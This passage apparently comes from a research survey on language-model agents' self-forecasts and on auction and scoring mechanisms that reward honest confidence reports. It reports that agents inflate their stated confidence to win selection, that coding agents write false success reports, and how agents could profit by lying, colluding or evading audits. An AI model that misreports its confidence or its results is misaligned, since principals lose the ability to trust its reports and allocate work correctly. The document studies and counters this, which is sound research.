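The GPT models' caution in MarketBench did not carry over to harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger code changes. A forecasting agent built on the same model as the working agent could read the code but not run it before giving an estimate.

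| Model family | Stated, MarketBench | Solved, MarketBench | Stated, SWE-bench Pro | Solved, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |

The GPT model and the prompts differed slightly between the studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, success rates fell by more than half, while the average forecast fell for only one model and rose for the other two. Whether a model appears to underestimate or overestimate its success seems to depend largely on how hard the tasks are. A self-history card from the easier set would have pointed GPT-5.2 toward higher forecasts, which would have been wrong for the harder set. The forecasts also only weakly separated tasks the models solved from those they failed, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64.

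Training better models may improve their calibration without improving their ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that newer models were better calibrated on two sets of agent tasks, but on one of them, the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, that ability had stagnated or declined.

All of these models now have successors, and tests from October and November 2026 still show overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overstated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, and two small models overstated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen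 never did. A router relying on those forecasts would have had no basis for choosing between them, and if it had broken the tie by price, it would have picked Qwen.

The widest gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. After they removed unclear and already settled problems, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these and settled nine (10.3%). Part of the gap is probably due to the optimizer's curse, because a model that searches a whole field for problems it expects to solve will pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

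Its forecasts were far too high, but they were still useful for choosing among the problems. The AUROC was 0.714, though the exact figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on related problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who started with the highest forecasts would have saved a lot of effort.

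Bids also depend on expected cost, which models tend to underestimate in tokens and overestimate in minutes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models underestimated their token use on 500 coding tasks, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer agents how many minutes a task would take them. Most forecasts were too long, including 83% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. An auction that charged for time would therefore make these agents look slower than they are, and one that charged for tokens might make them look too cheap.

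Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for markets in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. In their auction, companies that run models submit predicted success rates and costs, and a payment rule that depends on the outcome discourages inflated bids. The auction balanced cost and quality better than central routers did, even with errors in the predictions. This needn't conflict with MarketBench, because the bidders are companies, which can base their bids on thousands of past jobs instead of the model's stated confidence.

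## Auctions that pay agents by outcome

An auction can discourage inflated bids by making the winner's pay depend on its results. Researchers worked out how to do this long before language models could bid. They studied a principal who wants one of several agents to do a task, when only the agents know their costs and chances of success.

Early bidding schemes for computer systems did not need such a payment. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), a program announces a task, other programs can reply with bids, and the announcer picks the best one. The winner reports back when it has finished and may subcontract parts of the work, much as an orchestrator and its subagents do today. The scheme assumed that bids were honest, which was reasonable in the setting that *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes, where the programs cooperate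 on a shared problem and gain nothing by winning work they would do badly.

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) dropped the assumption that agents are honest. In its model, agents care only about their own profit, and each can misstate both its cost and its chance of success.

### Paying for claims and paying for results

Suppose a completed task is worth 100 to the principal. Agent A would succeed with probability 0.9 at a cost of 30, and agent B with probability 0.5 at a cost of 10. Each agent bears its cost whether it succeeds or fails. The expected net value is 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 if A does the task and 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 if B does, so A should get it.

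The principal could try to adapt the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The task goes to the agent with the highest reported net value, and the winner receives the value it reported minus its rival's reported net value. If both are honest, A receives 90 − 40 = 50 and keeps 20 after its cost. But if B claims a 0.95 chance of success, its reported net value rises to 85, so it wins, receives 95 − 60 = 35 and keeps 25. B's true success rate has no effect on what it earns, and it would earn more by claiming a chance of 1.

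Paying only for success doesn't solve the problem either. If the principal paid 50 for a completed task and nothing for a failed one, B would expect to gain 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 from winning, so it would claim whatever probability of success it needed to win the task. In a version of this rule that Porter and colleagues describe, attempts cost the agents nothing, and every agent claims to be certain of success.

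The solution is to base the winner's payment on the value it delivers instead of the value it reported. The winner receives 100 if it succeeds or 0 if it fails, minus the rival's reported net value in either case. If the result is negative, the winner pays that amount as a fine.

| Winner | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reporting honestly | 60 | −40 | 30 | 20 |
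| B, claiming 0.95 | 40 | −60 | 10 | −20 |

### Why truth is the best bid

Let *V* be the value of the task, *p* and *c* the agent's true chance of success and true cost, and *R* the highest net value that any rival reports, or zero if no rival offers a positive one. A winner expects

*pV* − *R* − *c* = (*pV* − *c*) − *R*

which is its true net value minus *R*. The agent's own report doesn't appear in this expression, so the report affects only whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable when the agent's true net value is above *R*, and in that case an honest report wins. If the true net value is below *R*, an exaggeration large enough to win brings a loss. If it is above *R*, an understatement large enough to lose gives up a profit. Truth is therefore at least as good as any other report, whatever the rivals report and whether or not they are honest. Economists call such a report a dominant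 strategy.

Some misreports, however, don't lower the agent's expected payment. A could claim to be certain of success and still expect 20, because it would have won anyway and its payment wouldn't change. Under the Brier reward, by contrast, every misreport lowers the agent's expected score. The auction selects the right agent, but the winning bid isn't a reliable forecast for decisions such as whether to arrange a backup.

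The rule also removes the incentive to win the task and then skip the work. If A did nothing, it would save its cost of 30 but pay a fine of 40, ending up with −40 instead of an expected 20.

The principal keeps *R* in every case. When A wins, the principal has 100 − 60 = 40 after a success and 0 + 40 = 40 after a failure, so A carries all the risk. With only one bidder, *R* is zero and that agent gets the whole net value. A principal could set a minimum for *R*, but would then sometimes leave a worthwhile task undone.

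### Agents that cannot lose

A makes 30 when it succeeds and loses 70 when it fails. Porter and colleagues assume that agents care only about their average profit, which is 20 here, but a small company might reasonably decline this gamble.

A worse problem arises when agents can't pay fines, which economists call limited liability. If a failed agent receives nothing instead of being fined, B expects to gain 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 by lying, so the auction attracts the agents it was meant to deter.

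The principal could require a deposit that an agent forfeits if it fails. B breaks even on its lie when the deposit is 20, so any larger deposit keeps it out. An agent with the same cost and a 0.65 chance of success has a net value of 55, and it would take a deposit of about 46 to deter it from outbidding A. As a liar's net value approaches A's 60, the necessary deposit approaches the full fine of 60. A modest deposit can still be useful, because the agents it fails to deter are only slightly worse than A.

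Giving the winner an advance to cover the fine doesn't help if the winner can keep the money. If B received 60 in advance for winning, it would expect to gain 40 from its lie. To preserve the incentives, the principal would have to give each bidder its advance whether it won or lost. That would take 40 for A and 60 for B, but the principal earns only 40 from the auction. Porter and colleagues reject a similar subsidy because the payments would be unacceptably high.

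A language model has no money of its own, so its operator has to post the deposit, or a training process has to turn the fine into lower reward. A fine deters nothing if the agent doesn't need the credits it loses, or if the operator can escape the fine by registering the same agent under a new name.

### Unseen failures and mistaken beliefs

The principal must also be able to tell success from failure. Success pays the winner more than failure by the full value of the task, so an agent that has failed gains 100 if it can pass the failure off as a success. This gives agents a strong reason to write false reports, which coding agents already do without any stated payoff. An imperfect check also weakens the rule. If a test passed 40% of failed attempts, B would pass with probability 0.7 and would break even by claiming 0.95 against A's honest bid.

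Outcome payments make agents report what they believe, which may be wrong. If B wrongly believes its chance is 0.95, it bids as the liar did and loses 20 per task on average. The principal gains, because *R* is now A's 60 instead of B's 40, but A misses out on a profit of 20, and the combined gain of everyone involved falls from 60 to 40. B's operator can see the losses, though, and has a reason to correct the bids.

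An underconfident agent gets no such warning. If A believes its chance of success is 0.6, it reports a net value of 30 and loses to B. The principal then keeps 30 instead of 40, and A never finds out that its chance was actually 0.9. Most of the models in MarketBench were underconfident.

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not realize that it does best by bidding truthfully. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests language-model agents in auctions, notes that people have often failed to bid truthfully in sealed-bid second-price auctions. They do better in a clock auction, where the price rises and each bidder decides when to drop out, although the same bidder should win at the same price. Porter and colleagues' rule would also work as a clock auction. The principal would ask each agent whether it would accept 100 − *x* for success and a fine of *x* for failure, and raise *x* until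 one agent remained. B should drop out at 40, which leaves A with the same contract as before. This might suit language models because each question concerns a single gamble, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models respond to payoffs much better when they don't have to calculate them.

### Tasks that depend on each other

For one task, or for several whose values simply add up, Porter and colleagues prove that their rule has four properties:

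- Truth is a dominant strategy.
- An honest agent never expects a loss.
- The principal never runs a deficit.
- The allocation maximizes the expected value of the completed work minus the agents' costs.

They also prove that no rule can guarantee all four properties when there are at least two agents and two tasks and the value of one task depends on whether others succeed. In one of their examples, the principal gains 3 if two tasks both succeed and nothing otherwise. Each agent can do one of the tasks for certain and at no cost. Because the project is worth nothing if either agent is missing, the rule pays each agent 3, so the principal pays 6 for something worth 3. The other three properties still hold if the principal accepts possible deficits. An orchestrator that splits up a job is often in this position, because most of a program may be worth little without the rest.

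When one task can start only after another has succeeded, no rule can guarantee all four properties, even if the tasks' values add up. If the values don't add up either, no rule can all at once make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do, choose the best allocation, and protect honest agents from expected losses.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a delivery in two legs. If the first agent drops the parcel, the second pays a fine without having had a chance to carry it. Suppose the first agent claims a 0.5 chance of success when its true chance is zero. The second agent then does best to claim that it would fail too, so that the principal chooses another route. Porter and colleagues offer a modified rule under which an agent does best to report honestly, provided that the other agents are honest.

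The fines and deficits become much smaller if the principal can verify what each agent spent. In Porter and colleagues' mechanism for this case, the principal reimburses actual costs and gives every agent, including those that did no work, a small share of the realised value minus the costs. Suppose A and B each get a 10% share. When A does the task, each expects a bonus of 6. If B wins with a lie, each expects only 4, so B prefers to let A do the task. If A fails, it now loses 3 instead of 70, and the principal expects to keep 48 of the 60. With smaller shares, the principal keeps almost everything, even when tasks depend on each other. As with the modified rule, reporting truthfully is each agent's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

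This could suit language-model agents, because model providers already meter the tokens these agents use. But lying now costs B only 2, compared with 20 under the original rule. If being selected gives B anything worth more than 2, such as a better track record, B will lie again.

### Auctions built for language-model agents

Several recent systems hold auctions among language-model agents, but few make the winner pay for failure. The routing auction of Chen, Xin and colleagues, in which companies bid, at least makes payment depend on the outcome. Four other systems from 2026 handle failure differently: the routing framework in *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues), the voting scheme in *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari), the auctions of plans in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues), and *Agora*, which auctions parts of a task.

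| System | What agents report | Who bears a failure | What the developers prove | Agents that lied in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Costs, which a proxy meters | The client | Clients do best by bidding honestly, and their payments cover costs | Simulated bidders with fixed strategies |
| Kesari and Kesari | Competence, and whom they vote for | The user, and agents that go unpaid | Voting for a more competent neighbour never hurts | Models free to misreport, one at a time |
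| Alazraki and colleagues | A plan for the task | The user | Nothing about honest bids | None |
| *Agora* | Confidence from 0 to 1 | The user | Nothing about honest bids | None |

Liu and colleagues send requests through a trusted proxy, a program that observes each agent's speed, cost and quality and predicts them for the next request. Agents therefore have little opportunity to exaggerate their performance. The clients, rather than the agents, bid by stating how much they value a result. Each client pays the agent's cost plus the value other clients lose because that client's request takes up capacity.

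The proof of honest bidding covers only the clients. Liu and colleagues assume that agents report their costs honestly, although they promise "truthful capability reporting" in their abstract. The payment formula also uses predicted quality, so a client pays the same for a bad answer as for a good one. A poor agent is penalized only later, when the proxy lowers the agent's predicted quality and sends it less work.

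In Liu and colleagues' simulation, honest agents earned more over 100 rounds than agents that always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. They attribute the difference to penalties for deviations in performance, but their payment formula contains no such penalty. The dishonest bidders also appear to be agents, which the proof doesn't cover. Even without these problems, outperforming three fixed strategies wouldn't show that honest bidding earns more than every possible dishonest strategy.

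In Kesari and Kesari's scheme, agents form a network, and each can keep its vote or pass it to a neighbour. The group with the most votes gets the task, and the agents whose votes were decisive share the payment according to the competence they reported. An agent may report more competence than it has if a neighbour it votes for can deliver it. Any other exaggeration incurs a penalty.

The proofs rely mainly on the penalty, which Kesari and Kesari treat as infinite, so no rational agent would risk it. They also assume that an agent's true competence is private, even from the ledger that calculates the payments, yet they write that the ledger can detect misreporting from the competence reports. If the ledger only compares reports with one another, a group of agents that all exaggerate could escape detection. In the running example, B's claim of 0.95 would pass if a neighbour had falsely claimed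 the same.

The scheme doesn't lead agents to reveal their full competence to one another either. In one simulated network, an agent with a competence of 0.9 did best by revealing just enough to win its neighbours' votes. It earned 0.2 when it told them its competence was 0.7, but only 0.1 when it told them 0.8.

Kesari and Kesari also placed one language model at a time among programmed agents that followed the best strategy. GPT-5-mini gave its vote to the recipient that strategy would have chosen in 81% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 46%. The models' reported competence differed from the best report by 0.03 to 0.07 on average. These averages don't separate permitted exaggeration from lies, so they can't show whether the penalty kept the models honest. In the tests on real benchmarks, the researchers set each agent's competence from its measured accuracy, so the agents could not misreport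 it.

### Bidding with a plan

Alazraki and colleagues ask each of four agents for a short plan. The agents run on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers use a formula to estimate each agent's cost from the length of its plan and the price of its model. They estimate the plan's value from how unpredictable its text is and from scores given by all four models, including the one that wrote it. The agent whose plan has the lowest cost minus value wins and carries out the plan.

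Agents in the auction solved 67.3% of search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and 61.1% of coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. The auction cut spending by 42% on search and 25% on coding. A plan gives judges something to examine, unlike a stated confidence level on its own. But a bidder could still understate its cost by writing a short plan for a long job.

The system also has a memory of past auctions that could help agents win bids without doing the tasks well. When an expensive model is about to win, the cheaper ones see pairs of winning and losing plans from similar tasks and may submit a revised plan. The memory records which plan won the auction, not whether it solved the task. El and Zou found that training on an audience's choices can increase false claims, and a memory of winning bids might have a similar effect. Here, accuracy was about one percentage point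 higher with the memory than without it, so the memory did no visible harm.

Alazraki and colleagues found that results got worse when they removed the bidder's score of its own plan, so these self-assessments were useful. However, the models gained nothing from winning. If the agents belonged to different companies that earned money from the work, each agent would have a reason to give its own plan the highest score.

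### Correcting bids instead of charging for them

*Agora* statistically corrects each agent's stated confidence using past results before it compares the bids. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the correction.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
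| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in research papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, as one would expect if the most overconfident agents won. The corrected auction did better on all five, but some of the gains are small or have other causes. AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, the auction scored 71.9% when the system was told which answers were right as it went along, and 70.7% without that feedback. Splitting the questions into steps had already raised the single model to 70.0% without an auction.

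The published prompt includes a request for a confidence but not the rule that the highest score wins the task, so the models in these tests had no stated reason to lie. The correction would also work against simple lies. If B claimed 0.95 on every task and succeeded on half of them, the system would learn to treat its 0.95 as 0.5, and A would win without anyone paying a fine.

A more careful B could report honestly on the benchmark questions used to fit the correction and exaggerate only on live tasks. *Agora* can update the correction during use, but only when a reliable check, such as a unit test, shows whether the work succeeded. A principal with such a check could also charge B for its failures.

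## Confidence reports that decide which agent is selected

An auction that pays by outcome can pick the right agent without revealing that agent's chance of success. Some principals need to know this chance, for example to decide how much weight to give the agent's evidence. The Brier reward reveals it, but only if the agent gains nothing else from its report. Zhou and colleagues studied systems where this condition fails because a limited number of places go to the agents that report the highest confidence.

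### Why small lies pay

Suppose an agent believes it has a 0.50 chance of success, and the cutoff for being selected is a report just under 0.60. Reporting 0.60 lowers its expected Brier reward by 0.10², or 0.01. If being selected is worth 0.05 to the agent, the lie leaves it 0.04 better off.

In general, an exaggeration of size *d* costs *w* × *d*², where *w* is the weight of the Brier reward, and a place brings a fixed benefit *b*. Crossing the cutoff pays whenever

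*b* > *w* × *d*²

With a benefit of 0.05 and a weight of 1, every agent less than about 0.22 below the cutoff gains by overstating its confidence. Agents further below the cutoff and those already above it do best to report honestly.

A heavier Brier reward deters more of these lies, but no finite weight deters all of them. A weight of 5 would make the agent in the example indifferent between honesty and lying. But at that weight, an agent that believed 0.55 would lose only 0.0125 by reporting 0.60, and removing its gain would take a weight of 20. An agent whose belief was even closer to 0.60 would require a still higher weight, because the Brier penalty for a lie shrinks with the square of the lie's size while the benefit of being selected stays the same.

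The router could instead hold a lottery in which an agent's chance of selection equals its report. With the same benefit and a weight of 1, every agent would inflate its report by 0.025, or by less if the full amount would push the report above 1. The router could subtract this amount, but the lottery would often select weak agents.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, propose setting the approval threshold above the chance of success the principal requires. Suppose the principal wants to approve every agent with at least a 0.4 chance of success, approval is worth 0.09 to an agent, and the Brier reward has a weight of 1. The principal announces that it will approve reports of 0.7 or more. An agent that believes its chance is 0.4 would lose an expected 0.3² = 0.09 by claiming 0.7, which equals the value of approval. Agents below 0.4 would lose more than approval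 is worth, so they report honestly and the principal rejects them. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 claim 0.7, and agents above 0.7 have no reason to lie. The principal approves exactly the agents it wants, even though many of the reports are false.

This works for a fixed standard, but less well when agents compete for a few places, because agents that believe 0.45 and 0.65 send the same report. The principal must also know how much the agents value approval. If they valued it at more than 0.6² = 0.36, some agents with beliefs below 0.4 would gain by claiming certainty, and no bar could exclude them.

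### What models did when they knew the payoffs

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. Six agents answered 200 queries that required searching the web, and a router selected two agents for each query. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first gathered evidence and stated its confidence that the evidence was relevant. The researchers then froze the evidence and asked the same model for a final confidence under one of three conditions. In the neutral condition, they simply asked again. In the second, the instructions offered a reward for being selected, and in the third, they offered both that reward and a Brier reward.

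The table covers 1,200 reports per condition. The last column counts only agents whose first confidence was too low for a place.

| Condition | Average confidence, compared with neutral | Average distance from first report | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection, plus Brier reward | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

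The neutral condition matters because models change their answers when asked twice. Even with no reward, the second report differed from the first by 0.185 on average, so the first is only a rough measure of a model's confidence. But none of these changes took an agent over the cutoff, whereas nearly every eligible agent crossed it when selection was rewarded.

The Brier reward reduced the exaggeration, but probably not by making honesty the best choice. In these experiments, selection earned a reward of 1 and the Brier reward had a weight of 1. Exaggerating on a scale from 0 to 1 could lower the Brier reward by at most 1, so every agent below the cutoff could gain by crossing it. Perhaps the agents that stayed below took the mention of accuracy as a request for honesty, or failed to work out which report would earn the most. In a later test with a tool that calculated the payoffs, 75.3%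 crossed the cutoff under the same combination of rewards.

Using the rates at which a language model had misreported, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much of the loss from exaggerated reports a user in their delegation game could recover by discounting what the agent reported. A user who believed the reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model misreported, she could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest.

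### Cancelling the benefit

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed how to restore honesty when the principal knows what the agent stands to gain. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony into a rented banquet hall if the chance is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so benefits if the mayor rents it. The mayor pays the forecaster for accuracy using a proper scoring rule and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The forecaster's total gain then depends only on the accuracy of the forecast.

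For an AI agent, this rule, which Zhou and colleagues call compensated proper scoring, has three steps:

1. The router selects agents by their reports, and each selected agent receives its benefit.
2. The principal charges each selected agent the value of that benefit.
3. The principal pays every agent the Brier reward once it knows the outcome.

The agent whose true confidence is 0.50 expects a Brier reward of 0.75 if it reports honestly and 0.74 if it claims 0.60. The benefit of 0.05 raises the value of the false claim to 0.79. The charge lowers it back to 0.74, so the agent does better by reporting honestly.

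The agent doesn't need to know the router's cutoff, because the principal can promise to deduct from the agent's payment whatever the agent gains from the decision. But an agent that is free to leave may refuse these terms. If being selected is worth 1 to an agent, it pays 1 when selected and expects less than 1 back from the Brier reward, so it makes a net payment to the principal. To persuade agents to take part, the principal can add a fixed amount to every agent's payment, whether or not the agent is selected, without changing the incentives. In the hardest case, an agent might expect to get the decision it wants by saying nothing, and the principal would have to pay it enough to give up that chance. Boutilier therefore advises asking experts who have little at stake in the decision or who want what the principal wants.

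A charge that takes back the benefit of being selected is useful when that benefit comes with selection automatically, such as attention from users or influence over the final answer. However, these benefits are also the hardest to value. If the benefit is a credit that the platform awards for selection, the platform could just stop awarding it.

### Charging for the place

Zhou and colleagues keep Boutilier's charge and the Brier reward, and add two payments that depend on which agent is selected. The selected agent receives a credit if an audit finds that it succeeded, and it pays for the value that other agents would have provided in its place. This second payment plays the same role as the rival's net value in the auction of Porter and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues call their mechanism audited pivot scoring, using the economists' term "pivot" for an agent whose presence changes the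 outcome for others.

Suppose only one agent can be selected, success is worth 1, and a rival has reported a 0.6 chance of success. Another agent believes its own chance is 0.4 but considers reporting 0.7.

| Expected payoff | Reports 0.4, rival gets the place | Reports 0.7, agent gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the place, after the charge for it | 0 | 0 |
| Brier reward | 0.76 | 0.67 |
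| Total under compensated scoring | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Credit for the agent's own success | 0 | 0.40 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.60 |
| Total under audited pivot scoring | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The lie lowers the agent's payoff by 0.09 under compensated scoring and by 0.29 under audited pivot scoring. The additional 0.20 is the difference between the rival's reported chance of success and the agent's own chance. Being selected adds to the agent's payoff only if the agent believes it is more likely to succeed than the rival claims to be, which is also when the principal would want to select it.

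Without the Brier reward, the credit and the charge would still lead to the right selection but would not reveal the agent's exact probability. In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, an agent that believed the probability was 0.165 would have earned the same from any report between 0.01 and 0.36, because none of those reports changed who was selected. With the Brier reward added, 0.165 was the single best report.

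Both rules make honesty the best choice if the principal values the benefit correctly and the agent maximizes its expected payoff. In close calls, however, an agent loses more by lying under audited pivot scoring. If the rival's report is 0.1 above the agent's belief, lying to win lowers the agent's expected payoff by at least about 0.01 under compensated scoring and about 0.11 under audited pivot scoring. Audited pivot scoring therefore leaves more room for mistakes in calculating payoffs.

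### Models with a calculator

Zhou and colleagues tested the two remedies by giving the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each report they could submit. The tool didn't mark the best option, and the model made the final choice. The next table shows the results on the 200 queries. An exact match means the router selected the same agents in the same order as it would have from their first reports.

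| Payment rule | Average distance from first report | Crossed the cutoff | Exact matches | Chose the best-paying report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, benefit not cancelled | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Both remedies removed almost all of the exaggeration. Under the simpler one, agents' reports were closer to their first reports and matched them exactly more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). Under audited pivot scoring, slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff and the Brier score was slightly better, at 0.403 compared with 0.412.

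These results show that the models usually picked the report with the highest expected payoff from a short list. The list always included the model's first report, which had the highest expected payoff under both remedies. This task is much easier than reading a payment rule and working out that honest reporting has the highest expected payoff. Zhou and colleagues did not test either remedy without the calculator, so the experiment can't show whether a model that only reads the rules would stop exaggerating. A developer could supply a calculator in practice, but it might then be simpler to have the software submit the model's first report.

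### What an optimizer did in replay

Most of the other results that favour audited pivot scoring come from replays in which a program, rather than a language model, chose the reports. Zhou and colleagues treated each agent's first report as its belief, and the program calculated which report would earn that agent the most. These replays check the mathematics and show how much the scoring method matters if agents follow their incentives perfectly.

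In one replay, six specialist agents had diagnosed 50 faults in a database, and a router passed two diagnoses on for further work. The router's choices met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases with the uncancelled Brier reward and in 90.7% with audited pivot scoring. In the web search replay, audited pivot scoring brought the quality of the selected documents to within 0.001 of what honest reports would have produced.

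Compensated scoring did equally well when the program calculated payoffs exactly and could choose the agent's belief, as the theory predicts. But when Zhou and colleagues added random errors of typical size 0.05 to the calculations, the program changed who was selected, or in what order, in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Larger payments under audited pivot scoring explain only a little of this gap, since raising the weight of compensated scoring to match them reduced its rate only to 17.2%. A weight of 8 made the two rules about equally robust, but it would also multiply the variance that audits add to the Brier payments by 64.

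The replay with errors suggests that audited pivot scoring should work better for agents that make mistakes, but the language models produced fewer exact matches under it. They also chose the report with the highest payoff less often, even though the tool had calculated every payoff for them. Random errors may therefore be a poor model of the mistakes language models make. This evidence does not show that either rule is clearly better.

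Another replay shows why honest reports don't guarantee good selection. Zhou and colleagues had the agents revise their confidence together before reporting, which cut the Brier score of their beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. But the quality of the documents the router would select from those beliefs fell from 0.453 to 0.364. Although the revised beliefs were more accurate on average, they were worse for ranking the agents, and paying for honest reports preserved that worse ranking.

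### Mispriced benefits and rare audits

Both remedies depend on knowing what selection is worth to an agent. If a place is worth 1 and the principal charges 0.95, a benefit of 0.05 remains, as in the first example. Under compensated scoring with a weight of 1, every agent within about 0.22 of the cutoff gains by lying. With one place and audited pivot scoring, the agent must also cover the difference between its own chance and its rival's report, so the lie pays only when

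0.05 > *d* + *d*²

If the charge for being selected is too low, agents within about 0.05 of the cutoff still gain by overstating their confidence. They are close to the agents they displace, so each does little harm, but a router that needs the exact ranking will still often get it wrong. In a replay with the benefit of selection mispriced by 5%, exact matches fell from 100% to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. If the charge is too high, an agent just above the cutoff gains by understating its confidence to avoid being selected.

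An error of 5% seems optimistic for many real benefits. A company whose agent wins a task may gain a customer, useful data or a better track record, and the principal can't easily observe what these are worth. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee, along with collusion and cases where agents change their work as well as their reports to earn more.

Infrequent audits make payments more variable. The principal audits each agent with a fixed probability and divides the payment by that probability, which keeps the average payment the same. Suppose it audits one report in ten under compensated scoring. An unselected agent that honestly reports 0.4 receives nothing nine times out of ten. When audited, it receives 8.4 if it failed and 6.4 if it succeeded. Its average payment is still 0.76, but it may go a long time without being paid. At this audit rate, the variance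 of payments under audited pivot scoring was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web search task and 30 times as high in the database task. In more than half of the cases, the principal audited nobody. A better way of choosing whom to audit could help, but the guarantee requires that the choice not depend on the reports.

Volatile payments matter if agents dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the Brier reward does not ensure honest reports from such agents. An agent that reports 0.5 earns 0.75 whether it succeeds or fails, so a cautious agent has a reason to move its report towards 0.5. The principal can correct for this if it knows how the agent values money, by setting payments so that their utility to the agent equals the score. For example, if the agent's utility is the square root of the payment, the principal would pay the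 square of the score. In practice, the principal would have to estimate the agent's attitude to risk, which is also private, to learn its confidence.

### When the choice hides the outcome

Zhou and colleagues could audit agents that the router did not select, because every agent had gathered its evidence before reporting. Often, though, only the selected agent does any work, so nobody finds out how the others would have done. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where a principal chooses among several actions using people's forecasts of each action's results.

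The missing outcomes can make forecasters lie even if they don't care which action the principal takes. Suppose an orchestrator asks an adviser to forecast how likely agents A and B are to complete a task, gives the task to the agent with the higher forecast, and pays the adviser a Brier reward only for its forecast about that agent. The adviser believes that A has a 0.5 chance and B a 0.1 chance. If it reports both beliefs honestly, A gets the task and the adviser expects a reward of 0.75. If it reports 0.05 for A instead, B gets the task and the adviser expects 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody will discover the lie about A, because A never attempts the task, and the chance of completing the task falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

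*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always taking the option with the best forecast can remove the incentive for honesty under any scoring rule. One solution is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the payment by the probability of choosing the option that was picked. If the orchestrator gave the leading agent a 90% chance of getting the task and the other agent 10%, the adviser would expect the sum of its scores on both forecasts, 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66, and lying about either would lower that sum.

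This works for the same reason as random audits and has a similar drawback. In the example, the orchestrator knowingly gives one task in ten to the worse agent, which lowers the average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.46. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a related outcome that the principal can observe whichever option it chooses. If the principal can find a good enough proxy, it can then always take the best option. Otherwise, it could occasionally pay an unselected agent to do the task, to learn how well that agent would have done.

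### Do payments move a language model?

All of these rules assume that an agent tries to maximize its payoff. For a language model, "payoff" can mean a number in a prompt, a reward during training or money that goes to the model's owner. These work differently, so evidence about one is of little use for understanding the others.

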